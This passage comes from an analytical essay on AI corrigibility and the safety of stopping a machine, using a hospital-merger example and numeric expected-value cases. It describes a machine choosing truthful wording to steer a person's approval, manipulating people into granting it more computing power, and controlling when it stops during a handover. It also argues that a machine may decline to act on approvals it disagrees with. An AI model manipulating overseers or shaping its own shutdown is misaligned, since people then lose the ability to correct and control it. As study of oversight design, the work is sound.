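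Nayebi's truthfulness term does not remove the problem, because once the higher terms are satisfied, his machine chooses among true messages by their effect on her reply. Suppose it assigns the merger a value of 4 and refusal a value of 0. Opening with the deaths prevented gets approval 90% of the time, and opening with the longer journeys gets it 30% of the time. The expected values are 3.6 and 1.2, so the machine opens with the deaths prevented. If the merger is really worth −5, choosing that message over the other lowers the average result from −1.5 to −4.5.

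Nayebi notes that the low-impact term might leave only one permissible message, but this depends on what the designer counts as impact. Carey and Everitt's conditions rule out threats and deception that keep a person from stopping a harmful machine, but they do not rule out all manipulation. For example, a machine could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the total effect was good. A designer could have someone with no stake in the plan choose the wording instead of the machine, but that person would then have some of the same influence.

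### When stopping is not safe

Defenders of obedience can reply that the damage is limited, because people need authority mainly to stop machines, and stopping is usually safe. If stopping is worth 0, a refusal unrelated to the plan's merits can only bring the result closer to 0. Obeying the resident therefore halves both the gain of 4 and the loss of 2 in the table of policies.

The reply does not extend to approvals. Suppose the machine expects a plan to be worth −4 and would otherwise drop it. If a person answering at random approves the plan half the time, and the machine obeys, it loses 2 on average. A designer can avoid this by making refusals binding and treating approvals as permission that the machine may decline to use. This also fits consent theory, because permission to operate does not oblige a surgeon to operate.

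Stopping may do serious harm once a plan is under way. Suppose the region has closed its three small maternity units and the large one has not yet opened. Finishing is still worth 4 on average, but stopping is now worth −20. If the resident refuses 30% of the time for no good reason, obeying her is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2 on average. Nayebi's analysis of repeated rounds does not cover this case, because it assumes that stopping is harmless in the starting state. Asking before the first unit closes would address the problem, and so would having a plan at each stage for reopening the units.

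Carey and Everitt mention that directly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. It may also be ineffective if the system has already passed its work to other agents. They suggest that a proper shutdown should end the machine's influence and return control to people responsibly. But a machine that is allowed to keep running until the handover is complete has some control over when it stops.

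Stopping also leaves existing harms in place. In a revised version of his paper, Nayebi measures impact against what would have happened if the machine had done nothing at that step. The two deaths a year are part of that baseline, so the machine is not penalized for allowing them. Because the penalty counts changes in either direction, it could also be penalized for preventing the deaths, depending on which effects the designer measures.

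Whether stopping the machine remains safe depends partly on what people can still do without it. If it has run the hospitals' rotas for ten years and nobody else knows how, switching it off could leave wards without staff. To keep the option of switching it off safely, the hospitals would have to keep training people to write rotas by hand, and paying for that training, even in years when nobody uses the option.
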